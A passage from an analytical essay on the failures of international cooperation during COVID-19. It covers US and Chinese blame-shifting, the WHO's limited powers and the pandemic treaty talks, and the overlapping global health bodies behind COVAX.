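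## Did leaders gain at home by blaming foreigners?

When American and Chinese officials insulted each other in 2020, they may have been speaking mainly to audiences at home. A leader who expects to win support by blaming foreigners has a reason not to work with them, regardless of the balance of power between their countries. There is good evidence that politicians in both countries tried to shift blame abroad, but much less evidence that it helped them.

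### Avoiding blame and rallying support

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to a loss than to an equal gain. Suppose voters weigh losses twice as heavily as gains. A policy that brings them gains of 10 and losses of 8 leaves them better off, but its political value to the leader is 10 − 16, or −6. If the leader persuades voters that someone else caused half the loss, they blame the leader for only 4, and the political value rises to 10 − 8, or 2, without any change in the policy.

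Besides finding a scapegoat, Weaver wrote, politicians can keep a dangerous subject off the agenda or pass a decision to somebody else. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) adds that they can choose policies that carry little risk of blame. None of these methods requires blaming foreigners, since even a president looking for a scapegoat can blame a state governor.

Diversionary theory, by contrast, holds that leaders in trouble at home pick quarrels with other countries so that people will rally behind the government. The idea comes from sociology, where Lewis Coser had argued that an outside enemy unites a group only if the group already has some unity and sees the enemy as a threat to all its members. In a 1989 review of the theory, Jack Levy noted that historians could point to many wars that seemed to fit it, but statistical studies had found little consistent link between trouble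 at home and conflict abroad.

The two theories differ on whether leaders can still cooperate with the country they attack. A leader who only wants to escape blame can work with that country quietly once voters are convinced, but one who needs a conflict to rally support loses support by ending it. Almost any enemy can serve as a diversion, while a scapegoat has to be a plausible cause of the loss. American attacks on China look more like blame avoidance, because the virus was first found there. The United States in 2020 also lacked the unity that Coser thought a rally required.

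### From blame to refusal

Blame can lead to a refusal to cooperate. Leaders may blame foreigners when losses mount at home, a foreign target is available, and blaming it carries little risk. Once the target responds, any cooperation with it looks like weakness.

The first three steps are easy to see in the American case. By mid-May 2020, tens of thousands of Americans had died and the economy was shrinking fast. The virus had come from China, and calling it the "Chinese virus" required no money and no vote in Congress. Trump used the term in a tweet in mid-March. *When blame avoidance backfires* (Porumbescu, Moynihan and colleagues, 2022) cites research which found that conservative media outlets soon increased their use of the term by 800%.

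China also blamed the United States, and each side could say that the other had started it. A few days before Trump's tweet, a Chinese spokesman had suggested that the American military brought the virus to Wuhan. By April, Chinese state media were buying advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that blamed the United States for the pandemic and did not disclose who had paid for them, according to Freedom House (2020), an American group that monitors political freedom. Chinese state media also covered violence against Asian Americans. Kim, in *Anti-Asian Racism and the Rise of Hawkish Mass Opinion in China*, examines this coverage and how it affects what Chinese citizens want from foreign policy.

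The last step does the most harm. Suppose a joint plan with China would raise a president's approval by 4 points by saving lives. If the president has spent months calling China an enemy, signing the plan might also lose 6 points among loyal supporters. Refusing would then be the better political choice, and the president's own attacks would have created the deadlock.

### Why international bodies are easy to blame

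An international body is an even more convenient target than a rival state, because it has no voters in the country that attacks it and cannot retaliate with tariffs. *Ordinary Patterns in an Extraordinary Crisis* gives three more reasons: most such bodies have their headquarters in a few rich countries, most people have no good way to judge their work, and their staff serve many governments that want different things, so whatever they do will annoy some of those governments.

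Critics can also attack an international body as unaccountable when governments cannot easily control its staff, or as a tool of its most powerful members when governments can. The WHO's limited independence from its member states exposed it to the second charge, and Trump accused it of giving in to Chinese pressure when he halted American funding.

Health agencies also face what the virologist guiding Germany's response called the "prevention paradox". When precautions work, people see quiet hospitals and closed shops, and wonder why the shops had to close. The WHO therefore risks criticism for deaths if it holds back and for overreacting if it acts boldly.

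### The Republican campaign memo

The clearest evidence of intent is the *Corona Big Book* (2020), a 57-page memo dated 17 April 2020. A leading Republican strategist wrote it, and the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, sent it to campaigns (Isenstadt, 2020, Politico). The memo set out three main messages: China had caused the pandemic by covering it up, Democrats were soft on China, and Republicans would push for sanctions.

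The memo also scripted answers to awkward questions. It advised candidates who were asked whether the crisis was Trump's fault, "don't defend Trump, other than the China Travel Ban -- attack China". They were to reply that American health officials had acted late because China had lied. This is a clear case of blame avoidance, since the answer admits a failure at home but gives it a foreign cause.

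Judging by its table of contents, the memo devoted about 27 pages to attacking China and four to attacking the WHO. It also mentioned the WHO in a softer scripted answer, which had candidates say they wished everyone had acted earlier, including elected officials and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The memo also attacked support for cooperation with China. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman who had chaired the first hearing on the outbreak in the House of Representatives, had said that the United States should be "working hand in hand" with the Chinese. The memo listed this remark as evidence that Democrats were weak on China. A politician who read it would have learned that an opponent could use a proposal for a joint response against them in an advertisement.

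Campaigns followed this approach. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that the Trump campaign and its allies were spending millions of dollars on ads portraying Joe Biden as soft on China. Republicans running for lower offices in Pennsylvania used similar language before the state's June primary.

Still, the memo is weak evidence of why Trump himself turned on the WHO. It came from strategists for Senate candidates, and its advice not to defend Trump infuriated his campaign, according to Politico's account in Political Wire's *Trump Campaign Lashes Out at ‘Don’t Defend Trump’ Memo* (2020). The quarrel illustrates that individual politicians, rather than governments, are motivated to avoid blame, since a senator could survive by letting the president take it.

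### What Chinese media told people at home

China's leaders also had to explain a failure. Police had punished Li Wenliang, a doctor, for warning colleagues about the virus, and his death on 6 February 2020 caused so much public anger that the government sent a team to investigate his case. *Pandemics and Propaganda* (2020) describes how the Chinese Communist Party used state media to deflect blame at home and abroad. Stevens (2025), in *Gripped by fear*, argues that Chinese nationalism regularly serves this purpose by directing everyday discontent away from the party and towards foreign enemies.

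*Does Negative Propaganda against Foreign Rivals Cultivate Regime-Stabilizing Attitudes?* provides more systematic evidence from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform similar to Twitter. It draws on more than 800,000 posts from five news outlets that the state owns or influences. Two people classified a sample of posts about foreign countries by hand, and a program classified the rest with about 82% accuracy. Before 2020, usually between a quarter and a half of the state-owned outlets' posts about foreign countries were negative about Western democracies. The share rose significantly after the pandemic began and fell after January 2021.

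The rise fits blame avoidance, but the fall is harder to interpret because it coincided with a rapid drop in new American cases. State media may simply have reported more bad news from abroad when there was more of it. Separating the two explanations requires checking whether state media criticized other countries more when things got worse in China.

*How the Authoritarian Government Delivers Messages Through Social Media* (Cheng 2021), an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, tested whether People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, criticised foreign governments more as China's outbreak worsened. Cheng classified by hand 9,824 posts that the newspaper published on Weibo between January and June 2020. The share of posts criticising foreign governments did rise, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Readers responded more to positive posts about other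 countries than to negative ones. Six months is a short period for such a test, particularly because the worst of China's outbreak was over by the end of March.

Some hostile messages may have had little to do with the pandemic. Carothers (2024) argues that anti-American messages in Chinese state media serve purposes at home and that some of them would continue even if relations with the United States improved.

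### Did the public accept the blame?

If blaming China worked, people who heard the accusation should have blamed their own government less. Porumbescu and colleagues tested this with 1,439 Americans in late June 2020, when the country had reported more than 120,000 deaths. Most participants read a short text about testing that used a randomly assigned term, either "Chinese virus" or "COVID-19". The text gave either the percentage of people seeking a test who could get one or the percentage who could not. A baseline group saw neither the terms nor the figures. Participants then wrote who in the United States had done a bad job of responding to the pandemic, and software sorted their answers by topic.

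The accusation backfired on Trump, as participants who read "Chinese virus" were significantly more likely to blame him than those who read "COVID-19", and less likely to blame state governments or the public. Conservatives accounted for much of this effect. China did not appear in any of the five most common topics in participants' open-ended answers. When participants chose from a list instead, the term very slightly increased blame of Chinese residents of the United States but not of the Chinese government. By contrast, conservatives who saw favourable testing figures blamed Trump less often.

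This experiment probably understates what blaming China could achieve. The question was about who had done badly in the United States, which steered people away from blaming foreigners. By June, Trump had used the term so often that reading it may mainly have reminded people of him. A two-word label is also a much weaker message than a detailed accusation that China hid the outbreak.

Three months earlier, the same label had made no detectable difference. On 25 and 26 March, 1,200 Americans read a message about the virus that used one name or the other, then rated how much the federal government deserved blame, from 0 to 100. The average was about 50 in both groups. "Chinese virus" raised it by 1 point, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the label is unlikely to have reduced blame by more than 3 points. Political outlook mattered far more. Liberals averaged 61 and conservatives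 about 30, which left few people for a change of name to persuade. Both experiments recruited people through an online marketplace for small jobs, so neither sample represents all Americans.

Blaming an international body may work a little better. In a survey experiment in Kenya, Abouharb, Brown and colleagues (2024) found that blaming the IMF for painful economic reforms had a small but statistically significant effect on support for the government. Kenyans had reason to believe the accusation, because the IMF attaches conditions to its loans. The WHO, by contrast, could not order the United States to do anything.

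Experiments in China show a different pattern. In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, Mattingly and Yao found that nationalist propaganda made people angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and that the hostility lasted up to a week. The propaganda did not change how they rated their government's performance or how willing they said they were to protest. In the Weibo study's experiment, people who read a state media post about disorder in the United States became more afraid, thought less of Western democracy and wanted democratic reform less, but did not become significantly more supportive of their own government. Chinese leaders may still benefit, because people who fear democracy are less likely to demand it.

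### What the polls add

American polls suggest why blaming foreigners gave leaders little protection. Ipsos' *What happens on Twitter doesn't stay on Twitter* found that 44% of Americans blamed particular people or organisations for the pandemic, and two-thirds of that group, or about 29% of all Americans, blamed China or Chinese people. The Tony Blair Institute found that more people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany named the Chinese government than their own as most responsible for the severity of the pandemic. But AP-NORC's *More Americans blame U.S. government than other countries or WHO* reported in October 2020 that more Americans attributed the situation in the United States to the US government's actions than to foreign governments or the WHO.

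These results are compatible, because a voter can blame China for letting the virus spread and also blame Trump for what happened after it arrived. An accusation against China could therefore be widely believed and still do little to help an American president.

Morning Consult's *More Voters Blame Trump for COVID-19 Spread* compared polls from mid-April and late May 2020, when Republicans were attacking China. Over that period, voters became less likely to blame China for the spread of the virus in the United States and more likely to blame Trump. Approval of his handling of the pandemic still held steady at 44%. The polls had no comparison group, so they cannot show what would have happened if he had not attacked China.

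Politicians may refuse a joint plan simply because they expect to gain from blaming foreigners, so the strategy can damage cooperation even if it doesn't work. The strategists behind the Republican memo evidently expected such a gain.

Evidence on what the public wanted is mostly correlational. Lin (2021), in *COVID-19 and American Attitudes toward U.S.-China Disputes*, found that Americans who blamed only the Chinese government for the pandemic's impact on the United States were more likely to favour higher tariffs and confrontation in the South China Sea than those who blamed both governments. This held after Lin adjusted for nationalism and general hawkishness. But people who already disliked China may have been more inclined both to blame it and to want to punish it. The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China began rising after 2017, before the pandemic, and reached 73%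 in 2020.

Blaming foreigners did not turn the wider public against cooperation. In Pew Research Center's 2020 survey of advanced economies, the prevailing view was that more international cooperation would have reduced coronavirus cases. Leaders who refused to cooperate were probably responding to their own supporters more than to the public as a whole.

### Deserved blame and cheap talk

China deserved some of the blame. Associated Press' *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* (2020) reported that officials stayed silent from 14 to 20 January. The Republican memo quoted this report, including its acknowledgement that governments around the world had "dragged their feet for weeks and even months". The WHO was also at fault. In *The World Health Organization and the Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Good (2021) accepts that leaders may have denounced the WHO to distract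 from their own failures, but blames it for poor organisation and misguided preparations.

An accusation can be true and still be made to avoid blame, and its timing helps show why it was made. On 24 January 2020, four days after the silence ended, Trump publicly thanked China for its efforts and transparency. The attacks became frequent only in March, as criticism of the American response grew. Ignorance does not explain the delay well, because according to the memo, American officials already suspected in January that China was lying about its numbers. But Trump had just signed a trade agreement with China, which gave him another reason to be polite at first.

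Harsh words also don't always prevent cooperation, since Chinese masks still reached Massachusetts. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* reports two survey experiments on China's territorial disputes in which citizens approved of vague threats that their government never carried out. They objected more when it explicitly threatened force and then did nothing. Leaders can apparently still make deals if they keep their insults vague.

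Rhetoric did more harm when cooperation had to be public. Countries can ship masks without agreeing on an account of the pandemic, but they must agree on the wording of a joint statement, as the G7's dispute over the name "Wuhan virus" showed. The US decision to leave the WHO went beyond rhetoric because it had legal and financial consequences.

China's government poses a different problem for this explanation, because it blamed foreigners without facing a national election. Blame avoidance can still explain this if leaders fear any kind of public anger, as the reaction to Li Wenliang's death suggests they did. But fear of public anger is too common among governments to explain why only some attacked international bodies. Pew found that most of the publics it surveyed rated their country's response as good, but Americans and Britons did not. Yet in September 2020 Britain announced a 30% increase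 in its funding for the WHO, two months after the United States gave notice that it would leave.

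## Were the WHO and its rules too weak by design?

Britain gave the WHO extra money, but the agency still lacked powers that its member states had withheld. Some scholars think those missing powers explain more of the failure than any leader's conduct does. If they are right, a better-designed agency might have held governments to a common plan in 2020, even with the same leaders in office.

### What the WHO could do in January 2020

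The WHO's powers in an outbreak come mostly from the International Health Regulations, which governments rewrote in 2005 after an epidemic of SARS, a deadly lung disease that had spread from China. A government that finds a potential international emergency has 24 hours to report it. After consulting a committee of experts and the country concerned, the WHO's director-general can declare an emergency and recommend what other governments should do about travel and trade. The declaration gives the WHO no additional money or enforcement power (Lencucha and Bandara, 2021, *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*).

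The WHO cannot send inspectors into a country that does not want them. An international team studying the origin of the coronavirus did not reach Wuhan until January 2021. *The WHO—Destined to Fail?* (Benvenisti, 2020) describes how the Regulations also restrict what the agency can do from outside. It may collect reports from doctors or the press, but it must try to verify them with the government before acting. It may pass them to other countries only if the government refuses to collaborate and the danger is large enough. It must normally tell the government where a report came from, which discourages whistleblowers.

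Governments responding to an outbreak in another country have even more freedom. They may adopt stricter measures than the WHO recommends if they can argue that nothing milder would protect their people as well. If the WHO disagrees, it can ask them to reconsider. After the 2009 swine flu pandemic, a review committee called the lack of enforceable sanctions the Regulations' most important structural shortcoming, but it recommended only that the WHO try to shame governments that went too far.

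### Why a government might report late

Reporting an outbreak is expensive. Hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during the SARS epidemic. Mexico's exports of fresh and chilled pork to Japan fell by more than 60% after the 2009 swine flu outbreak, although people do not catch flu from eating pork. Kenya lost tourists because of Ebola outbreaks in distant countries, so a government may also face pressure from its neighbours to keep quiet. Lencucha and Bandara, who collected these cases, conclude that withholding information can be a rational response to risk rather than a sign of incompetence.

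Suppose a government finds a cluster of unusual pneumonia that has a 10% chance of becoming an epidemic. If it reports the cluster, travel and trade restrictions will cost the country 5 units. If the epidemic comes, early warning will save the country 20 units and the rest of the world 200. The expected benefit of reporting is therefore 2 units for the country and 20 for everyone else. The government stays silent because the country would lose more than it could expect to gain, even though reporting would leave the world as a whole 17 units better off on average.

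As a remedy, Lencucha and Bandara suggest a fund to compensate countries that suffer for following the reporting rules. In the example, a payment of 4 would cut the cost of reporting to 1, so the government would report.

Another remedy is to make outbreaks harder to hide. Suppose the news may leak a few weeks later, too late to help contain the disease but early enough to bring the travel bans. By reporting, the government loses 5 and gains 2, a net loss of 3. If the chance of a leak is above 60%, it loses more than 3 on average by staying silent, so reporting becomes the better choice. An agency with its own sources makes a leak more likely, though a duty to name those sources to the government reduces the chance.

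China's conduct fits the example only in part. The WHO first learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the Wuhan health authority's website and from online reports, not from a notification by China's government. ProMED, a non-profit network that circulates news of outbreaks, was among the first to raise the alarm. Later delays included the six days of official silence in mid-January. After China confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, other countries did begin to turn its travellers away.

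But Chinese officials probably feared more than foreign travel bans. Local officials also answered to superiors in Beijing, and the police had already punished doctors for talking. Information can move slowly in such a system even when nobody has decided to hide it. During the SARS epidemic, a report marked "top secret" reportedly went unread for three days because nobody present had the authority to open it. A compensation fund would have done little about any of this, but an agency able to publish information from other sources might have done more.

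Much of the failure would have happened even with perfect reporting. The WHO formally warned every government on 30 January 2020, but many did little in response for weeks.

### An agency built for coordination

Benvenisti traces the WHO's missing powers to a mistake about what kind of problem disease is. In a coordination problem, everybody wants a common rule, and nobody gains by breaking it once it exists. Doctors everywhere benefit from using the same name for a disease, for example, so the WHO only has to choose one. In a cooperation problem, such as the prisoner's dilemma over export bans, a government can gain by breaking the rule, so somebody has to check what governments do and penalize violations.

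The WHO's founders in the 1940s assumed that all nations wanted to fight disease and mainly needed expert advice, so they gave the agency no means of monitoring or enforcement. Benvenisti argues that pandemics are among the hardest cooperation problems, because they involve trade and travel as well as medicine, and because some countries are far more vulnerable than others. Pandemics are also rare, so few leaders who cheat in one will still be in office for the next. White House economists estimated in 2019 that an influenza pandemic had a 4% chance of starting in any given year, or one every 25 years on average.

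The WHO acted as if it had stronger powers during the SARS epidemic of 2003, when its director-general was Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway. Within weeks the agency had obtained its own information, issued public travel warnings and sent experts to check what governments were doing. It publicly shamed China and gave it an ultimatum. Even supporters thought this went beyond its legal mandate. The agency was less firm with Canada, a rich member. According to Benvenisti, it dropped a travel warning for Toronto after six days, following Canadian protests at the highest level.

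Most governments approved at first, but when they rewrote the Regulations, they agreed to restrict the director-general's freedom. Rich countries wanted the WHO to get information from sources other than governments, but did not want it to censure their border measures. Developing countries wanted the WHO to depend on information that they supplied, and wanted countries that blocked trade to be held accountable. The two sides compromised on rules that were loose for both.

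This account may make the 2005 Regulations look worse than they were. They were a retreat from what Brundtland had done, but they improved on the previous law, which had covered only a few named diseases, and some lawyers called them historic. SARS was also much easier to contain than COVID-19, because people with SARS mostly infected others when they were visibly ill. The success of 2003 is therefore good evidence that a bold agency can get information from an unwilling government, but not that one could have stopped COVID-19.

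### The price of independence

A stronger WHO would have faced a different problem, which Johnson describes in *Ordinary Patterns in an Extraordinary Crisis*. Insulation protects an organisation's staff from member states that want to monitor, steer or reverse their work. Staff with too little insulation end up serving powerful members, while staff with too much can do less or more than members asked, so governments may complain either way.

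The WHO has faced both complaints. In Brundtland's campaign, staff did more than members had asked, and governments tightened the rules afterwards even though the campaign had succeeded. In 2020 the agency had too little protection from its members, partly because of its finances.

Member states had approved a WHO budget of about $4.8 billion for 2020 and 2021, or $2.4 billion a year, roughly a third of the budget of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Membership dues covered about a fifth of the WHO's budget. Nearly all the rest came from voluntary contributions, and donors earmarked close to nine-tenths of that money for particular programmes or places. The WHO was therefore free to allocate less than a third of its income as it chose.

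China controlled access to Wuhan and to the patient data, and under the Regulations the WHO had little hope of getting either without China's consent. The WHO probably praised China publicly in January to get that access. Money does not explain the praise, because China gave the agency far less than the United States did. The praise then helped to turn the United States, the WHO's largest donor, against it. An agency with inspectors and a guaranteed income would have had less reason to flatter either country.

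Johnson stresses, however, that governments can take back any authority they delegate, and that little stopped them from doing so in the middle of the pandemic. Benvenisti's remedy therefore depends on the consent of the governments it is supposed to restrain, and they have more reason to withdraw that consent as an agency gains more power to compel them.

### Rules that rely on capable states

The political scientists Lee Jones and Shahar Hameiri call it largely "utopian" to blame states for not giving the WHO authority over them, because global health rules were never supposed to work that way. International organisations now mostly write best practice for states to apply at home, so the rules are only as effective as the states that apply them. Jones and Hameiri call this approach metagovernance.

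Jones and Hameiri (2022) argue in *COVID-19 and the failure of the neoliberal regulatory state* that many of those states had lost the ability to do so. They attribute this to a long shift in which governments stopped providing services directly and instead regulated others who did. Before 2020, powerful states had stepped in during emergencies, as the United States did against Ebola. COVID-19 struck the powerful states too, so none was free to step in. On this view, stronger global rules would have changed little, and reformers should build up what countries can do for themselves.

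Good evidence shows that capacity was low. The American Academy's *The Challenges Revealed by COVID-19* notes that experts already knew far too few countries had the core capacities the Regulations require, such as working surveillance and laboratories. In 2018, countries in each region had about 60–70% of the required surveillance capacity. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, Guinea struggled even to collect accurate figures, and threatening it with penalties would not have made them more accurate.

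China is a much worse fit. Its laboratories could sequence an unknown virus within days, so a lack of equipment doesn't explain its silence in mid-January. Export bans don't fit well either, since a government needs a fair amount of capacity to stop masks at its border. Jones and Hameiri's comparison of Britain with South Korea is a weak test of whether market reforms were to blame, because South Korea had strengthened its disease control after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus.

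Capacity and willingness affect each other. A country that can make enough masks has less reason to ban their export. But limited capacity cannot explain why states refused small requests they were able to meet, such as reporting their export bans to the WTO.

### Did governments want a weak WHO?

If powerful governments keep the WHO weak on purpose, the real cause of weak cooperation is what those governments want. Benvenisti accepts that the WHO's designers may simply have tolerated that it would probably fall short. Wenham, Eccleston-Turner and Voss (2022), in *The futility of the pandemic treaty*, go further. They argue that governments treat outbreaks as threats to national security and protect their own people first, so a treaty based on solidarity would demand what governments had just refused to give. Several of the treaty's most vocal supporters were hoarding vaccines at the time.

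The attempt to repair the rules after COVID-19 is a test of whether the WHO was weak by design. If its weakness had been an oversight, governments now had good reason to correct it.

The amendments to the Regulations that governments adopted in 2024 corrected very little. They added a higher level of alarm called a pandemic emergency. Other changes were smaller. For example, the marked-up text from the Council of the European Union says that a government that is unsure whether an event is serious "should" keep the WHO advised, where the earlier text said it "may". The WHO still cannot inspect or punish a country.

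The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 after three years of talks. It is a new treaty rather than a revision of the old rules, and it explicitly denies the WHO any authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. Governments' duties under the agreement to prevent and watch for outbreaks depend on their resources and domestic law. According to the Global Health Technologies Coalition's *Pandemic Agreement Briefer* (2025), the United States and the EU wanted ambitious surveillance duties, but African governments objected that these would be unaffordable and unfair.

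So the weakness was mostly deliberate. The rules still mattered, because governments cannot rewrite them in the middle of an emergency. In January 2020 most governments would probably have liked the WHO to tell them more about Wuhan than China wanted, but their predecessors had made that difficult 15 years earlier. The design probably delayed the world's warning by some days or weeks.

### The unfinished bargain over pathogens

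The Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and at least 60 must then join before it takes effect (Greenup and Morich, 2025, *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*). The annex would set out how countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and what they get in return from the companies that use them to make vaccines, drugs and tests.

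The quarrel over sharing samples goes back to 2006, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu viruses to laboratories linked to the WHO after learning that drug companies were patenting modified strains. American officials replied that countries had a legal duty to share samples without preconditions. In 2011 the WHO introduced a framework that settled the matter for pandemic influenza but not for other diseases.

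*Pandemic Agreement on Hold* (Morich, 2026) explains that about 100 low- and middle-income countries now want a guaranteed share of medical products in return for sharing pathogens quickly. Rich countries want open access to genetic data and prefer more flexible commitments from companies, because they fear that rigid duties would discourage research. In late 2025 negotiators spent two meetings restoring language left out of the first draft, and the text grew from 7 pages to 37. They missed their May 2026 deadline.

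Two proposals have been under discussion since July. *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes an African model in which each country or region would keep its own samples and data. To use them, a manufacturer would have to sign a contract with the WHO to donate 10% of the resulting products and supply another 10% at cost. The EU's model would leave in place the many platforms where scientists already share sequences, some of them open to anyone, and add a WHO network with binding duties that vary with the type of user and the severity of the emergency.

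African governments have reason to fear that companies will take what they need from open databases and owe nothing, but requiring a contract before access cannot fully prevent that. The Shanghai laboratory put the coronavirus sequence online, so even under such a system any company could have started on a vaccine without signing. Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group, proposes that governments let companies sell pandemic products only if they have signed an agreement with the WHO on access to those products, however they obtained the pathogen. This would close the gap if the countries with the largest markets agreed to enforce it.

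Negotiators also disagree about when the benefits should start. In the earlier example, the government lost 3 on average by reporting the pneumonia cluster. If it could expect vaccine only in the 10% of cases that become epidemics, the vaccine would have to be worth 30 to make up the loss. If benefits also came in lesser emergencies, and 30% of clusters reached that stage, the benefits would have to be worth only 10.

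That is roughly what developing countries are asking for. In September 2026 a delegate told the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, that these countries could not accept a duty to share while rich countries refused benefits in the early stages of an outbreak. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that countries had still not agreed whether sharing would be a legal duty. Since June, the EU has partly accepted benefit-sharing in emergencies short of a pandemic, according to Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty*. Even so, the incentive to report would be indirect, because the products would go where the need was greatest and not specifically to the country that gave the warning.

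The delay is starting to hurt the talks. *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that when the Australian diplomat Madeleine Heywood left in July, she said her baby had been six months old when the process began and was now five and a half years old. Governments now aim to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

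Some of the other explanations for the failure of 2020 do little to explain this deadlock. The United States has left the WHO, and the main dispute is now between European and African governments, most of them without populist leaders, rather than between Washington and Beijing. As in 2005, each side wants strong rules for the other. Rich countries want firm duties on reporting, and poorer ones want firm duties on sharing vaccines. A bargain that binds both sides is at least conceivable, whereas it was not obviously possible with a leader who gained more from a quarrel than from a deal.

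Waiting may not help it, however. By January 2026 the United States had made 15 separate agreements that offered developing countries aid and commercial deals in exchange for samples and outbreak data. Each agreement gives a government a reason to trade its samples and data on its own instead of bargaining with its bloc in Geneva.

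## Did too many overlapping health bodies make the response worse?

The United States can seek samples outside the WHO partly because no single body is in charge of global health. The WHO shares the field with development banks, vaccine funds, charities and groups of governments, and none of them outranks the others. Raustiala and Victor's 2004 paper, *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, defined this kind of arrangement as a regime complex and warned that one institution's rules often contradict another's because governments rarely coordinate them closely.

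### Who paid whom in 2020

The WHO has had rivals for a long time. Gatti (2024), in *Contesting focality in global health governance*, traces how the World Bank challenged its central position from the 1970s onwards. By 2020 these were the main bodies with a part in responding to a pandemic:

| Body | Main job | Who governs it |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | Alerts, standards and advice | Member governments |
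| World Bank | Loans and grants to poorer countries | Member governments |
| Gavi | Buying vaccines for poorer countries | A board of governments, international agencies, companies and private members |
| CEPI (Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations) | Funding vaccine research | Investors' representatives and individual experts |
| Global Fund | Programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria | Donor and recipient governments, with private members |
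| Gates Foundation and Wellcome | Charitable grants | Private individuals |
| G7 and G20 | Political promises | Leaders of the member states |
| Regional bodies, such as the EU and the African Union | Joint policy and purchasing | Governments of the region |

Several global health organisations funded or helped govern one another. Gavi paid the WHO and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, for some of their work, although both sat on its board. The Gates Foundation gave money to nearly all the other organisations that later ran the joint COVID-19 effort, and sat on the boards of several. A government could therefore influence the same vaccine programme as a member of the WHO, a donor to Gavi and a participant in a G20 summit.

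Welsh judged that these arrangements mostly reinforced one another before the pandemic. But in that period the bodies rarely had to compete for the same scarce goods.

### When overlap helps

Critics of regime complexes worry about forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body is most likely to favor it. For example, GPPi's *The Intellectual Property and Public Health Regime Complex* (2025) describes how governments can raise the issue of drug patents at the WTO, the WHO or the World Intellectual Property Organization. A government that wants strong patents has reason to prefer the WTO, whose rules are enforceable, while one that wants cheap drugs may find more support at the WHO. But India and South Africa had no such choice when they proposed suspending patent rules, because only the WTO could suspend them.

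Overlap can also obscure who is responsible. If five organisations share a task and it fails, each can point to the other four.

The case for overlapping bodies depends on the alternative. Victor and Keohane argue in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* that a well-designed set of overlapping institutions can adapt better than any single regime governments would accept. In a lecture with the same title, Keohane (2010) conceded that an ideal comprehensive regime would be better, but he did not think one was politically possible. Governments have refused to strengthen the WHO, so it is reasonable to start from the same assumption for health.

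Having several health bodies provides spare capacity only if one can do another's job. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being blocked, independently of the others. If either of two bodies can buy vaccines, the chance that both are blocked is 1%. But if four bodies must each complete one step, the chance that at least one is blocked and the whole effort fails is about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). Adding bodies therefore lowers the risk of failure when they can replace one another, but raises it when every one of them is needed.

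### The ACT-Accelerator

The joint effort of 2020 resembled the second arrangement. On 24 April the WHO, France, the European Commission and the Gates Foundation launched the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator (ACT-Accelerator) to develop and share tests, treatments and vaccines. CEPI, Gavi and the WHO led the work on vaccines, which became COVAX. Other partners led the work on treatments, tests and health systems.

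The ACT-Accelerator was not a legal entity and had no governing board. Donors gave money directly to the partner organisations, each of which answered to its own board. *Governing the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator* (Moon, Armstrong and colleagues, 2022) reconstructed these arrangements from public documents and found that at least eight boards were legally responsible for the money. A council that included 27 governments could advise but could not make decisions. The heads of the partner organisations discussed strategy in a group that included no governments.

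Funding became lopsided because nobody could move money between tasks. By mid-2021, donors had covered almost all of the year's needs for vaccines, but only 10% for tests and 8% for health systems. A central board might have balanced this better, though donors who cared mainly about vaccines could have refused to pay for anything else.

Moon and colleagues belonged to a group that advised the WHO on the ethics of the ACT-Accelerator, so they knew the initiative well but were not entirely outside observers. They acknowledged that different governance might not have stopped rich governments from buying up vaccines.

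### How COVAX was meant to work

COVAX was meant to let rich and poor countries buy vaccines together, with Gavi running the purchasing. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for most of the doses going to 92 poorer countries. Gavi hoped that ordering for everyone at once would help it negotiate low prices and persuade manufacturers to build capacity before anyone knew which vaccines would work.

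*COVAX, Global Health Governance and the Failure of Multilateralism* (Brown, 2021) describes two contracts, one firm and one flexible, that self-financing members could choose between. Under the firm contract, a country paid $1.60 per dose in advance, guaranteed another $8.95, and could refuse a vaccine only if the price rose above twice the estimate. Under the flexible contract, it paid $3.10 per dose in advance and could turn down particular vaccines. A country of 10 million people that wanted two doses for a fifth of its population would need 4 million doses, so it would pay $6.4 million in advance under the firm contract and $12.4 million under the flexible one.

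COVAX appealed to self-financing countries as insurance against backing a vaccine that failed. If each candidate had a 20% chance of success, a country that backed only one would have a 20% chance of getting a working vaccine. A share in ten candidates, the number COVAX eventually signed deals for, would raise the chance of getting at least one that worked to about 89%, assuming that they succeeded or failed independently.

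Every country would receive enough vaccine for 20% of its people before any country received more, so that health workers and the most vulnerable everywhere could be vaccinated. This rule ignored how hard the virus had hit each country, but it was simple and guaranteed rich members a share.

### What happened instead

The richest buyers mostly stayed outside COVAX. *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023) reports that the United States, the EU, China and Russia had all signalled that they would not buy through COVAX by the time its design was final. Gavi's planners had expected rich countries to make some of their own deals, but not so many or so fast. Brown reports that high-income countries, with 14% of the world's population, bought 53% of the potential early supply. Brot für die Welt's *Pandemic of voluntarism* puts COVAX's share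 at 2.8 billion of the 17.5 billion doses that manufacturers had agreed to deliver by the end of 2021, or 16%.

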